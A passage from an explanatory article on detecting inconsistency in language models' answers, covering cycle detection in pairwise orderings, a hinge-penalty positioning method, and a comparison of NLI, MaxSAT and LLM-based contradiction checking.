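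A model that got every comparison backwards would have a perfect consistency score, and random guessing can also go undetected on a small test. If a model guesses once for each pair of three items, its answers contain a cycle only 25% of the time. With five items, the chance is 88%.

Lin and colleagues also tested a method that places the items on a line. If the model says that item i comes before item j, the method adds the penalty

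$$E_{ij} = \max(0,\; 1 + x_i - x_j)$$

where x is an item's position. The penalty is zero when i is at least one unit before j. A consistent set of answers can reach a total of zero by spacing the items far enough apart. Three answers that form a cycle can't, because the differences in position add up to zero and the total is at least 3 wherever the items are placed. A lowest possible total above zero therefore reveals a contradiction without a search for cycles.

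Both methods can also repair answers by changing those that don't fit the best order. Lin and colleagues report that this recovered the correct order when errors were rare. They drew a map of US states using the order from GPT-4o's answers about the states' positions, and it resembled the real map. The map from Qwen2-7B's answers was close to random.

Graphs of this kind work for orderings but not for all rules. The main options differ in what the tester must supply:

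| Method | Does it catch the height example? |
|---|---|
| NLI on each pair | No, because every pair is compatible |
| NLI with two statements joined as the premise | Yes, if the tester joins the right statements |
| Search for cycles in a graph | Yes, once a program has turned the statements into comparisons |
| MaxSAT with pairwise links | No, because there is no link to break |
| MaxSAT with a rule for transitivity | Yes, and it also handles other kinds of rule |
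| A language model reading all the statements | Possibly, but without a guarantee |

ConCoRD takes its links from pairwise NLI, so it would accept all three statements about height. The solver could handle the conflict only if someone gave it the rule that "taller than" is transitive.

A language model that reads all the statements together is often the only practical way to check ordinary prose, where no one has written the rules in advance. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* includes conflicts that depend on three documents. These were generally harder for models to detect than conflicts between two documents, but easier than contradictions within a single document.
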